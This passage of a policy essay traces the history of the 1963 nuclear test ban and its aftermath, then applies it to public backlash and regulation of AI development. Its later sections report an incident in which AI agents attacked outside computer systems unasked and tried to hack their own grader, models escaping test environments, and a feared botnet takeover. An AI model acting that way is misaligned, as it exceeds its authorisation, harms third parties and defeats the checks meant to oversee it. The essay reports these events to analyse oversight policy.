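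This argument has two limits. First, without a treaty the government would have paid for another full series in the Pacific in 1964, so it would have spent some of the money on tests anyway. Second, the readiness programme did not last. As underground tests proved useful, atmospheric tests seemed less necessary, and staying ready to resume them was expensive. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement from prompt resumption to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress forbade any spending on it.

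### The spread of weapons to other countries

The cost of underground testing would presumably burden a country with few resources more than a superpower. The 1970 essay, though hostile to the treaty, calls it the first pact against the spread of nuclear weapons because its signatories had promised to test only in a way that was difficult and expensive. In March 1959, however, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already warned the Americans that permitting any tests could give new nuclear powers a loophole.

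China refused to sign the treaty, so it was not forced to bear the extra cost of testing underground. It tested its first bomb in the atmosphere a year after the treaty took effect and continued atmospheric testing until 1980. Pifer counts 45 Chinese tests in total, about twice the number in the atmosphere, so China could test underground as well. The diplomatic pressure Kennedy had counted on did not stop the programme either.

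India signed the treaty in 1963 and kept to its terms. Its first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, was underground, and its government called it peaceful. The treaty certainly influenced the form of this test. India is also the best example of possible delay, since it had to prepare a shaft and could not simply drop a bomb or put one on a tower. But a shaft is a small part of a nuclear programme. India also had to obtain plutonium and decide that it wanted a bomb, and its leaders were divided on that for years. The treaty may have delayed India by months, but hardly by a decade.

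Israel also joined the treaty, and it is widely thought to have nuclear weapons, though it has never announced a test. Pifer mentions a suspicion that it exploded one off South Africa in 1979. A test in the atmosphere or at sea would have broken the treaty. Otherwise, Israel built its arsenal without any identified explosion, and a rule about where to test did not prevent it. The ban may have given Israel another reason to keep quiet, though its relations with Washington and its neighbours gave it stronger ones.

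In February 1963 McNamara estimated that eight more countries could gain the capability to build nuclear weapons within ten years, but only China openly joined the nuclear powers in that time. The test ban may deserve little credit for this, because many of the countries on such lists were American allies under American protection, and from 1968 a separate treaty obliged most states not to acquire nuclear weapons. The cost of testing underground seems never to have stopped a government that was determined to have a bomb. Much later, North Korea, one of the poorest and most isolated states in the world, carried out six underground tests.

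### A comparison that would isolate the treaty's effect

Comparing weapons development before and after 1963 cannot show whether the treaty slowed it, because too much else changed at the same time. Missiles were replacing bombers, better accuracy reduced the need for huge yields, and both superpowers had just finished their largest test series. France and China were not bound by the treaty and kept testing in the air, but their progress is also weak evidence of how the treaty affected other countries, because the two developed weapons at such different rates despite having the same freedom to test. France took eight and a half years to get from its first bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while China took less than three.

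A better comparison would be between weapon projects within one country. Historians would need the lists of tests that the American laboratories had planned for 1964 before the treaty, and the Soviet equivalents. They could separate the projects that could move underground from those that needed the open air, such as work on radar blackout or the largest bombs, and follow both groups through the next decade. If the two groups had been advancing at a similar pace until 1963 and the open-air group then fell behind, the gap would be a fair estimate of what the treaty prevented. Gilpatric's promise to preserve as many of the original aims as possible implies that officials did some of this sorting at the time. He put the details of the underground programme in a classified annex to his letter.

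The comparison would still have to account for whether the military wanted the weapons. A project for a 50-megaton bomb might have ended because the treaty blocked the test or because no commander wanted the bomb. The Chiefs' indifference to very large weapons suggests that lack of demand was often enough to end American projects. Soviet records would be more informative, since the Soviet Union had put far more effort into such bombs and therefore had more to give up.

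## Whether the partial ban delayed a full one or prepared it

In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three governments said they were seeking to end all nuclear test explosions "for all time". They did not sign a treaty banning tests in every environment until 1996, and that treaty is still not in force. Some critics blame the partial ban for the delay, because ending most fallout also removed much of the public pressure to go further. The physicist Bernard Feld, writing in 1975, thought the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster". Wittner, in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues instead that the treaty showed nuclear arms control was feasible and led to a series of further agreements.

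### How American protest faded

The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how quickly Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Senate approved the treaty. In 1959, 64 per cent named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, and war soon dropped off the list of problems people named. (The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* dates the second figure to 1964.) The Student Peace Union, a campus group founded in 1959, had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conferences, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. American magazines also published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963.

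Boyer thinks the treaty helped public concern about nuclear weapons fade, because it looked like progress and moved the explosions underground, leaving no new mushroom clouds to show on television. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that nuclear missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled, and so we scarcely think of them". Strontium-90 was just as invisible, but parents knew it was in the milk. Boyer also cites enthusiasm for nuclear power and the theory of deterrence, which held that large arsenals kept the peace because neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

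He is less convinced by explanations that would apply equally well to the 1950s. Another psychiatrist, Robert Jay Lifton, argued that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to think about, and others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Both may be true, but in 1958, when protest was growing, people had the same reasons for numbness and the Pentagon was already powerful.

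The test ban movement also had problems before the treaty. According to EBSCO, the treaty "accelerated" the loss of members at SANE, the largest American test ban group, which implies that the loss had already begun. In 1960 a senator had accused SANE of harbouring communists. Its board responded by barring communists from membership. Linus Pauling then resigned as a director, and the student branch broke away.

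### Vietnam, détente and the timing of the decline

The Vietnam War is the most common alternative explanation, and it clearly drew activists away. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, testing and the spread of weapons were together item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam. When a 1969 Gallup poll asked for the country's two or three most important problems, 63 per cent of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name that year.

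But the Vietnam War escalated sharply only in February 1965. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already writing that Americans' acute concern had passed, and the Student Peace Union collapsed that spring. Boyer mentions one Wisconsin student group that dropped the nuclear issue for Vietnam as early as the autumn of 1963, so the war had some effect before it escalated. On the whole, Vietnam better explains the American movement's failure to recover than its decline.

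Détente is harder to separate from the treaty. Rabinowitch blamed the fading of the Cuban crisis, the test ban and "vague signs" of better relations with Moscow, but the test ban was the clearest of those signs. The Gallup figures do not help much, because they recorded how many people named war, not fallout, as a problem, and fear of war would probably have fallen after Cuba anyway. Students for a Democratic Society, the leading group of the new student left, provides better evidence. Its 1963 manifesto cited the test ban agreement in arguing that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war, and the group, whose members might otherwise have joined the next campaign against the bomb, put its effort into other causes.

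Protest continued during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, even though the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing. The Student Peace Union began in those years, and thousands attended a SANE rally in New York in May 1960. Fallout from earlier tests was still coming down, and the unfinished talks in Geneva gave campaigners something to demand. Even so, a halt in testing was evidently not enough to quieten people. The signed treaty probably did more to calm them because it seemed to settle the matter.

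Outside the United States, by contrast, protest was larger after the treaty than before it. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored*, a chapter in a 1998 history of the upheavals of 1968, estimates that 200,000 people joined antinuclear marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962. By 1964 there were half a million marchers in 20 countries. If ending most fallout had been enough to end the movement, the marches should have shrunk right after the treaty. They did collapse within a few years, but that timing fits activists' move to Vietnam and other political causes better than it fits the end of atmospheric tests.

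### From the 1963 pledge to the 150-kiloton limit

The loss of public pressure affected policy only if governments would otherwise have gone further. Burr writes that President Lyndon Johnson had little interest in a comprehensive ban beyond its publicity value. The Pentagon opposed one because it would hinder work on missiles with several warheads. In 1966 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed banning only the larger underground tests, but the AEC objected and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, thought the idea was of "popgun" importance. Eisenhower had gone against similar objections in 1958 because he feared that more tests would harm the United States abroad. Johnson faced no comparable outcry, which is probably the best evidence that the partial ban made a full one easier to put off.

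Wittner, who argues that the treaty was a first step, concedes in an essay for OpEdNews that campaigners could win it in 1963 partly because the great powers were able to move their tests underground. But if a full ban was unattainable then, the alternative to a partial one may have been no treaty.

The 1963 pledge to seek an end to all tests gained some force through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose preamble recalls it. In that treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and all parties promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Edward Ifft writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the disarmament promise was widely understood to include a comprehensive test ban. Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons could therefore complain that the nuclear powers were not keeping their side of the bargain. They had little success at first. Richard Nixon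 told Henry Kissinger in private that the treaty had "nothing to do with the security" of the United States.

In 1974 the Soviet Union was pressing for a comprehensive ban. Nixon wanted a treaty to sign at that summer's Moscow summit, and agreed instead to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The American delegation, with Ifft as its deputy head, worked out the treaty in five weeks. The informal talks, where scientists from both sides argued their points at a blackboard, left the choice of the limit to the summit.

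The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and nearly three times that of the average American underground test. Ifft calls it a real constraint, since the Soviet Union held at least 24 tests above it between 1972 and 1976, the year the limit took effect. The United States gave up less, because larger explosions in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas and multi-megaton tests no longer seemed necessary. Disputes over suspected Soviet violations delayed ratification until 1990, although both countries had promised to observe the limit in the meantime.

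Jimmy Carter made the most serious attempt at a full ban during these quiet years. In 1977 his government opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain, and the three agreed on many of the terms. But the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories opposed the treaty, and relations with Moscow worsened. Carter also undercut his own policy in January 1979 by secretly offering to help China with its underground tests. Ronald Reagan later cancelled the talks. The argument that the partial ban delayed a full one is most persuasive here, because Carter wanted a treaty and had no large movement to support him against its opponents. Even with such a movement, he would have had trouble getting a treaty through the Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

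### Why protest returned without fallout

Mass protest revived in the early 1980s, almost twenty years after the last American and Soviet atmospheric tests. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the revival to the renewed arms race and "glib talk of nuclear war". Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups to return to the issue and that contamination from nuclear power plants had revived nuclear fears.

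The new American movement wanted both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg drafted its founding statement in 1980. Years earlier, she had learned that the 1963 talks stalled over whether to allow seven inspections or three, and had wondered why nobody settled on five. Support for the freeze reached 80 per cent in some polls.

People could therefore be mobilised against nuclear weapons even without fallout in their food, if they thought war was likely enough. This weakens the claim that the 1963 treaty removed the only thing that could move the public to protest. But fear of war depended on relations between the superpowers, and the crowds returned only after those relations had seriously broken down. Radiation also remained a motive. In Kazakhstan, where people lived near the main Soviet test site, protests helped to close it in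 1991.

Cortright (2025), in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, explains that the freeze campaign shifted its focus to a test ban after the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983 that had no effect on policy. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's tests and invited the United States to do the same. American groups collected more than a million signatures for a joint halt in three months, and thousands of people protested at the Nevada test site. In 1986 the House voted by 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton. The Senate refused to agree that year and in the next two, and Gorbachev resumed testing in 1987.

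Reagan offered instead to negotiate step by step towards ending tests if Gorbachev would first help improve verification of the 150-kiloton limit in the unfinished 1974 treaty. This gave a president who opposed a full ban something else to negotiate. The work was still useful, because the two governments agreed that inspectors could attend larger tests and measure their yields with a cable buried close to the bomb. Khrushchev had refused that degree of access even for a handful of inspections.

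### The 1991 conference and the American halt of 1992

Non-nuclear states also tried to turn the 1963 treaty into a full ban by amending it to cover underground tests. They used its amendment article to force a conference, which met in New York in January 1991. The United States and Britain, which were still testing, opposed the amendment, and either could veto it.

The United States stopped testing because Congress required it to. In 1991 the White House announced a programme of further underground tests. The next year Mike Kopetski, an Oregon congressman who had joined the Nevada protests, helped introduce a one-year moratorium, which the House passed easily. To win over the Senate, its supporters shortened the pause to nine months and recruited a hawkish Democrat, James Exon. Their bill also required negotiations on a treaty and an end to all tests after 1996. It passed by 68 votes to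 26. The sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included money for Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state, and he reluctantly signed it on 2 October 1992. The last American test had taken place the month before.

Cortright, who directed SANE for much of the 1980s, credits years of protest and lobbying. But much the same campaign had failed in the Senate from 1986 to 1988, so something else must have changed by 1992. The Soviet Union had announced a new halt to testing in October 1991 and then dissolved, which greatly weakened the argument about falling behind Moscow. The campaigners contributed by having a bill and experienced supporters ready when the Senate became willing to listen, whereas Carter had no equivalent movement to draw on.

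### The comprehensive treaty and why it is not in force

Bill Clinton extended the American moratorium in 1993, and talks on a comprehensive treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, writes that the talks made serious progress after the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 1995 to extend that treaty indefinitely. As part of that decision, the nuclear powers accepted a target of 1996 for finishing the test ban. This is the strongest evidence for the first-step view, because the non-nuclear states secured the target through a bargain that had carried forward the pledge of 1963. But securing it took more than a quarter of a century and the end of the Cold War.

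China and France announced that they needed a few more tests first, which strained the talks. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the final text in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

Of the 188 states that have signed the comprehensive test ban treaty, 179 have ratified it. It is not in force because its drafters required ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex, each of which had nuclear reactors, and nine of them have not ratified. The United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The 1963 treaty needed ratification only by its three original parties. The longer list was meant to bind every country that might plausibly build a bomb, but it also allowed any one of them to keep the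 treaty from taking effect.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that old warheads would stay reliable without explosive testing. Burr adds that the weapons laboratories gave the treaty lukewarm support at best, and that Republican opponents forced the vote before Clinton had made a serious case for it. Kennedy had campaigned for the partial ban for two months, and he also avoided much of this argument because that ban allowed underground tests. Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive treaty in 2023, citing the US failure to ratify. Other governments also justify waiting by pointing to rivals that have not joined.

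The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has influenced governments even though it is not in force. No state has openly carried out a nuclear explosion after signing it. India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017, have not signed.

### President Trump's order and the testing norm in 2026

On 29 October 2025 Donald Trump announced on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was not clear what he meant. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, defended a return to testing as a way of making sure the weapons work (Losey 2025, *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*). Two days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for the warheads, said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions"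 but trials of a weapon's other parts. The United States had carried out such trials throughout the moratorium, so on Wright's account the order changed little.

Vladimir Putin replied on 5 November that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the comprehensive treaty, but would respond if the United States or another party held a nuclear test. Russia was still objecting to the order in September 2026, when the foreign ministry's spokeswoman called it in effect a direct threat to the moratorium, Taisiya Zakharova (2026) reported for the state outlet Vesti. Both governments have described a new test as a response to somebody else's, which makes disputed accusations of testing dangerous. The United States has made one such accusation against China, over an alleged concealed test in 2020, and has also accused Russia of very small tests.

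At the United Nations on 31 August, the disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption of testing would risk "triggering reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Daryl Kimball gave a similar warning on 9 October in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but noted that no state was openly violating the treaty. He proposed that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites, since the treaty's inspections are unavailable until it is in force. In mid-November, ahead of a planned meeting of Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, Wolfsthal's *Don't Hold Your Breath* (2026) put the odds of a firm agreement on nuclear weapons at close to zero.

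As of early December 2026, no state is known to have resumed explosive nuclear testing. A year without a test is only modest evidence of restraint, because preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more, by Cortright's estimate. Representative Dina Titus of Nevada has introduced a bill to forbid explosive tests, and Senator Jacky Rosen, also of Nevada, has promised to do everything she can to stop them.

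## What the test ban suggests about public backlash against AI

Public alarm over fallout helped to end American, Soviet and British tests in the open air, but the three countries kept developing weapons by testing underground. Some people think an artificial intelligence (AI) accident bad enough to frighten the public would achieve more, by making governments halt AI development in time to prevent recursive self-improvement. In that process, AI systems build better AI systems, and each generation arrives sooner than the last.

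The history of the test ban suggests an argument against this:

1. Public backlash fixes on harm that people can see and trace to its cause.
2. Developers can often remove that harm and carry on with the work behind it.
3. Rivalry gives them a strong reason to carry on.
4. Governments therefore restrict the form of the activity and leave its pace alone.

The 1963 treaty fits this pattern fairly well. It ended most of the fallout, which people could trace to the bombs. But each superpower still feared that the other would pull ahead, and the treaty did not limit the number or yield of their underground tests.

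The 1958 moratorium fits the argument less well, because the three governments stopped underground tests too for almost three years. The difficulty of verifying a full ban also complicates the argument. One case cannot establish a rule, so each step needs checking against AI in December 2026.

### The harms that people notice

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the large buildings where companies train and run AI models. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The news outlet Capital B reported that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. Households notice all of these, and would notice them just as much if the data centres did computing unrelated to AI.

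Harm to children is also easy to understand. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. Courts may struggle to decide how much a chatbot contributed to a particular death, but a record of the conversation is more specific evidence than people downwind of the Nevada test site had.

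Officials and members of Congress have reacted to dangers that are much harder to see. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the American policy debate after April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. The announcement was enough to change the debate without a disaster.

An accident followed in the middle of the year, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the incident is easy to dismiss because it injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI,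 but he adds that similar, milder incidents have happened at his own company.

Some members of Congress responded to the OpenAI hack. On 23 July, two House members proposed a law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later another member, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The claim that backlash focuses on visible harm therefore describes voters better than legislators, who can respond to an incident that hurt nobody if they hear about it.

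People heard about this incident partly because the agents attacked another company. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies complained to the Senate in September that developers had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. ARI (2026) wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". A developer has as much reason to keep quiet about an accident confined to its own computers as the American and Soviet governments had to keep quiet about venting from underground tests.

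### Internal use as the counterpart of an underground test

Developers can remove many of the harms that voters notice without slowing their research. They can check users' ages or add warnings. If a model frightens people, they can withhold it from the public and keep using it within their own organisation. Such internal use often comes with fewer safeguards and greater capabilities than customers get.

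Internal use already matters a great deal to AI research. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on standard tests had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty".

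At face value, the company gained an extra year of progress, about 0.8 years of it from AI help. Without that help, it would have made about 1.2 years of progress in the same year. Test scores are an imperfect measure of research, though, and Salvaggio is sceptical of the very idea of self-improvement. He points out that METR has close ties to the industry, that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. The estimate may be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

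In his September essay, Amodei makes the stronger claim that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This doesn't require customers, so a law that restricted only public release would still allow the process people most want to stop.

In this respect the parallel with underground testing understates the problem. Underground tests were a slower and more expensive substitute for tests in the open air, whereas developers would use AI internally for this research even if nobody objected to public release.

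Developers have acknowledged the danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies whose published safety policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may include automating AI research. These policies are promises that the companies write for themselves. On 30 November 2026 Amodei went further and said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to improve future models. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

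Waiting a fortnight before using a new model to develop the next would be a small delay. If a developer finishes a model every 120 days and has been putting each one to work immediately, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 per cent, and by less if staff and older models kept working in the meantime. Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

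These steps are voluntary, like the 1958 moratorium, and the company can end them at any time. They still differ from the nuclear case, in which the AEC and the weapons laboratories fought even a pause in testing, because a leading AI developer is limiting its own hidden work and asking Congress to limit everyone's.

### The reasons to keep going

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) nevertheless calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Strauss and Teller similarly argued that a halt to testing would let the Soviet Union catch up. People find this argument persuasive partly because the rivals are real. Amodei also mentions the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. He profits from continued development, as the weapons laboratories did from continued testing,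 but that is no reason to think him insincere.

Competition among companies adds to the pressure, although Amodei thinks it can also spread good practice. He writes that when recruits tell Anthropic's rivals they chose Anthropic for some safety measure, the rivals soon become interested in that measure. He bases this on his own experience, and a measure that helps with hiring is probably easier to copy than a slower research programme.

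Many people who work on AI would accept a slower pace if others slowed down too. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal the models themselves. If so, an American developer that speeds up also speeds up its Chinese rivals. The argument is weaker the less Chinese developers depend on American work, but it is a reason to doubt that rivalry always justifies going faster.

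### What the current restrictions limit

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) for the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills before Congress that would set up a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. All three would establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in how much they would affect development.

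Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law, so the American government already focuses on release. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. Its July version called for independent audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

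The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would go much further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public use. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on companies' resources for development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

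The table sorts these bills and the other restrictions by what they limit.

| Restriction | What it limits | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Local votes against data centres | Where companies can build | Indirect, through the supply of computing power |
| Attorneys general's suits against OpenAI | How the company designs and describes a public product | Little, unless damages are very large |
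| House bills on chatbots and children | Chatbots without disclosures or age checks | Very little |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Powerful systems that their developers cannot shut down | None until somebody orders a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Secrecy about models and incidents | Little, unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Public release without approval | Indirect, through delayed sales |
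| SAFE AI Act | Release, internal use and growth in capabilities | Direct |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to build the next | Direct but small |

The bills on children come from Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The kill-switch entry is based on *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. According to the announcement, developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.

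Most of the entries concern the product or the building, as we would expect from the test ban. The SAFE AI Act is a clear exception. Its sponsors cite the recent accidents as their reason, and one of them, Sara Jacobs, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Campaigners have asked for the same reach, and in August ARI (2026) proposed that the federal government be able to see the models developers use internally and how far they have automated their research.

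But the argument is about what governments enact, and none of the three AI bills is law. A comprehensive test ban was also proposed in 1962 but was not enacted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026 and none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senators said then that neither his proposal nor the rival bills were advancing, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress eventually passes licensing for releases and drops the limits on growth, it will repeat the choice of 1963 quite closely.

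The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the doubled rate of progress that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

The European Union's AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems built and used only for scientific research and development. A company could argue that a model it uses only to do AI research is exempt.

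### Sales, buildings and escapes

Governments paid for nuclear weapons and their tests, but AI companies need customers, or investors who expect customers. A ban on public release could therefore cut off money for AI development, even if it didn't restrict research.

This is a serious objection to the argument from the test ban, but its force depends on how strict the ban on sales is. A developer could keep selling its older models and hold back only the newest, or sell what the newest model produces, such as software or drug designs, without letting anyone else use the model. Investors can also cover a gap in revenue. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported. But investors would be unlikely to keep funding a developer for long if they thought its best models would never earn anything. Delaying each release by a few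 months would probably not slow research much, but a lasting ban on sales might slow it a great deal.

AI also differs from nuclear testing in the buildings it needs. A few trailers and a tower in the Nevada desert bothered almost nobody, but a large data centre needs land, water and electricity, and its neighbours can vote. People who object only to their electricity bills could then slow AI development without meaning to. Local opposition did slow underground testing in Kazakhstan, where protesters in 1989 forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the year's 18 planned tests, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023).

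However, a builder refused by one county may just move to the next, much as the AEC moved its largest underground tests from Nevada to Alaska. Neighbours also can't tell by looking at a data centre whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a new model. If electricity and building sites became scarce, a company might serve fewer customers and keep its research going. Local votes will slow development only if there are enough of them to make computing power scarce everywhere, and 41 measures in ten states are far too few.

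The danger from an advanced model may also not stay inside the company. A well-contained underground test did no harm to people outside the site, so the public had little to object to. But the agents in the OpenAI incident attacked outsiders although nobody had released them for that purpose. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Everyone would see an accident like that, and people would blame AI development itself.

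Underground tests also leaked radioactive material, and governments tolerated the leaks. American testing continued for more than 20 years after the Baneberry accident. AI developers will propose better containment, as the testers did, and it may be enough for small accidents. But nuclear testers improved at containment while their bombs stayed about the same size. AI developers have to contain models that are getting more capable, so a method that works this year may fail the next. This difference weakens the argument more than the other two, because it means that moving AI out of public view may not remove the harm. It does not show that an accident would reveal the harm early enough.

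Harrison objects more broadly that protest has stopped other technologies despite money and rivalry. He argues that it contributed to Europe's unofficial moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s and to Germany's abandonment of nuclear power. He estimates that protest raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and that of Germany abandoning nuclear power by 10 to 30. He says he spent only a few hours on each case and has taken part in AI protests himself, so these numbers are rough guesses.

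The cases are still a useful correction because they suggest that backlash can stop a technology altogether when it cannot continue out of public view. Farmers cannot hide crops they grow for market, and power companies cannot hide a power station, but bomb designers could move their tests underground. AI developers can use their systems internally, but they also need customers and data centres, so AI is harder to hide than underground bomb tests and easier to hide than crops.

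### What makes a warning shot effective

Writers on AI use the term "warning shot" for an event that reveals a danger before the worst harm occurs. They generally agree that the size of the shock matters less than how people interpret it. People have to notice the event, find it surprising and blame it on AI. They also have to conclude that development should slow down, though they might equally conclude that the country needs better defences or more AI. Somebody also has to have a workable policy ready.

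*Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is pessimistic about several of these conditions. It argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any clear disaster will come from a much weaker system. Developers could then draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Teller made a similar argument for the "clean" bomb.

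The same essay gives two precedents. Before COVID-19, some experts had worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic could have prompted a ban on such research, whether or not it began with a laboratory leak, but the research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led the United States to overthrow the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them, because some officials already wanted to do so. A minor AI disaster might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. The Iraq example supports the point about preparation, but it is a poor model for how governments should choose their responses.

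The Bravo accident was sudden, frightening and clearly caused by a bomb, so it met most of the conditions about as well as any accident could. Even so, the moratorium came more than four years later and the treaty nine years later. A similar delay would be far too long for AI if Amodei is even roughly right about its pace. The current reaction has been quicker, with a bill in Congress within weeks of the OpenAI incident, but nobody has yet had to vote for a limit that would require giving up much.

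Public support may be easier to find than votes in Congress. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. But in the Gallup polls of 1957 and 1958, support for a test ban more than halved when the question left out a Russian promise to stop. Support for slowing AI may depend just as heavily on whether the question mentions China.

The policy that is ready first may also determine how far the backlash goes. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that passing it could "slam" the policy window shut and prevent stronger rules later. Critics of the 1963 treaty make the same complaint about the partial ban, which was also ready first because the West had already proposed a draft when Khrushchev changed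 his mind. After a serious AI accident, Congress will probably also turn to a bill that is already written and easy to pass. At present, a licence for public releases is easier to pass than a limit on what developers do inside their own companies.

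## What the test ban suggests about international limits on AI

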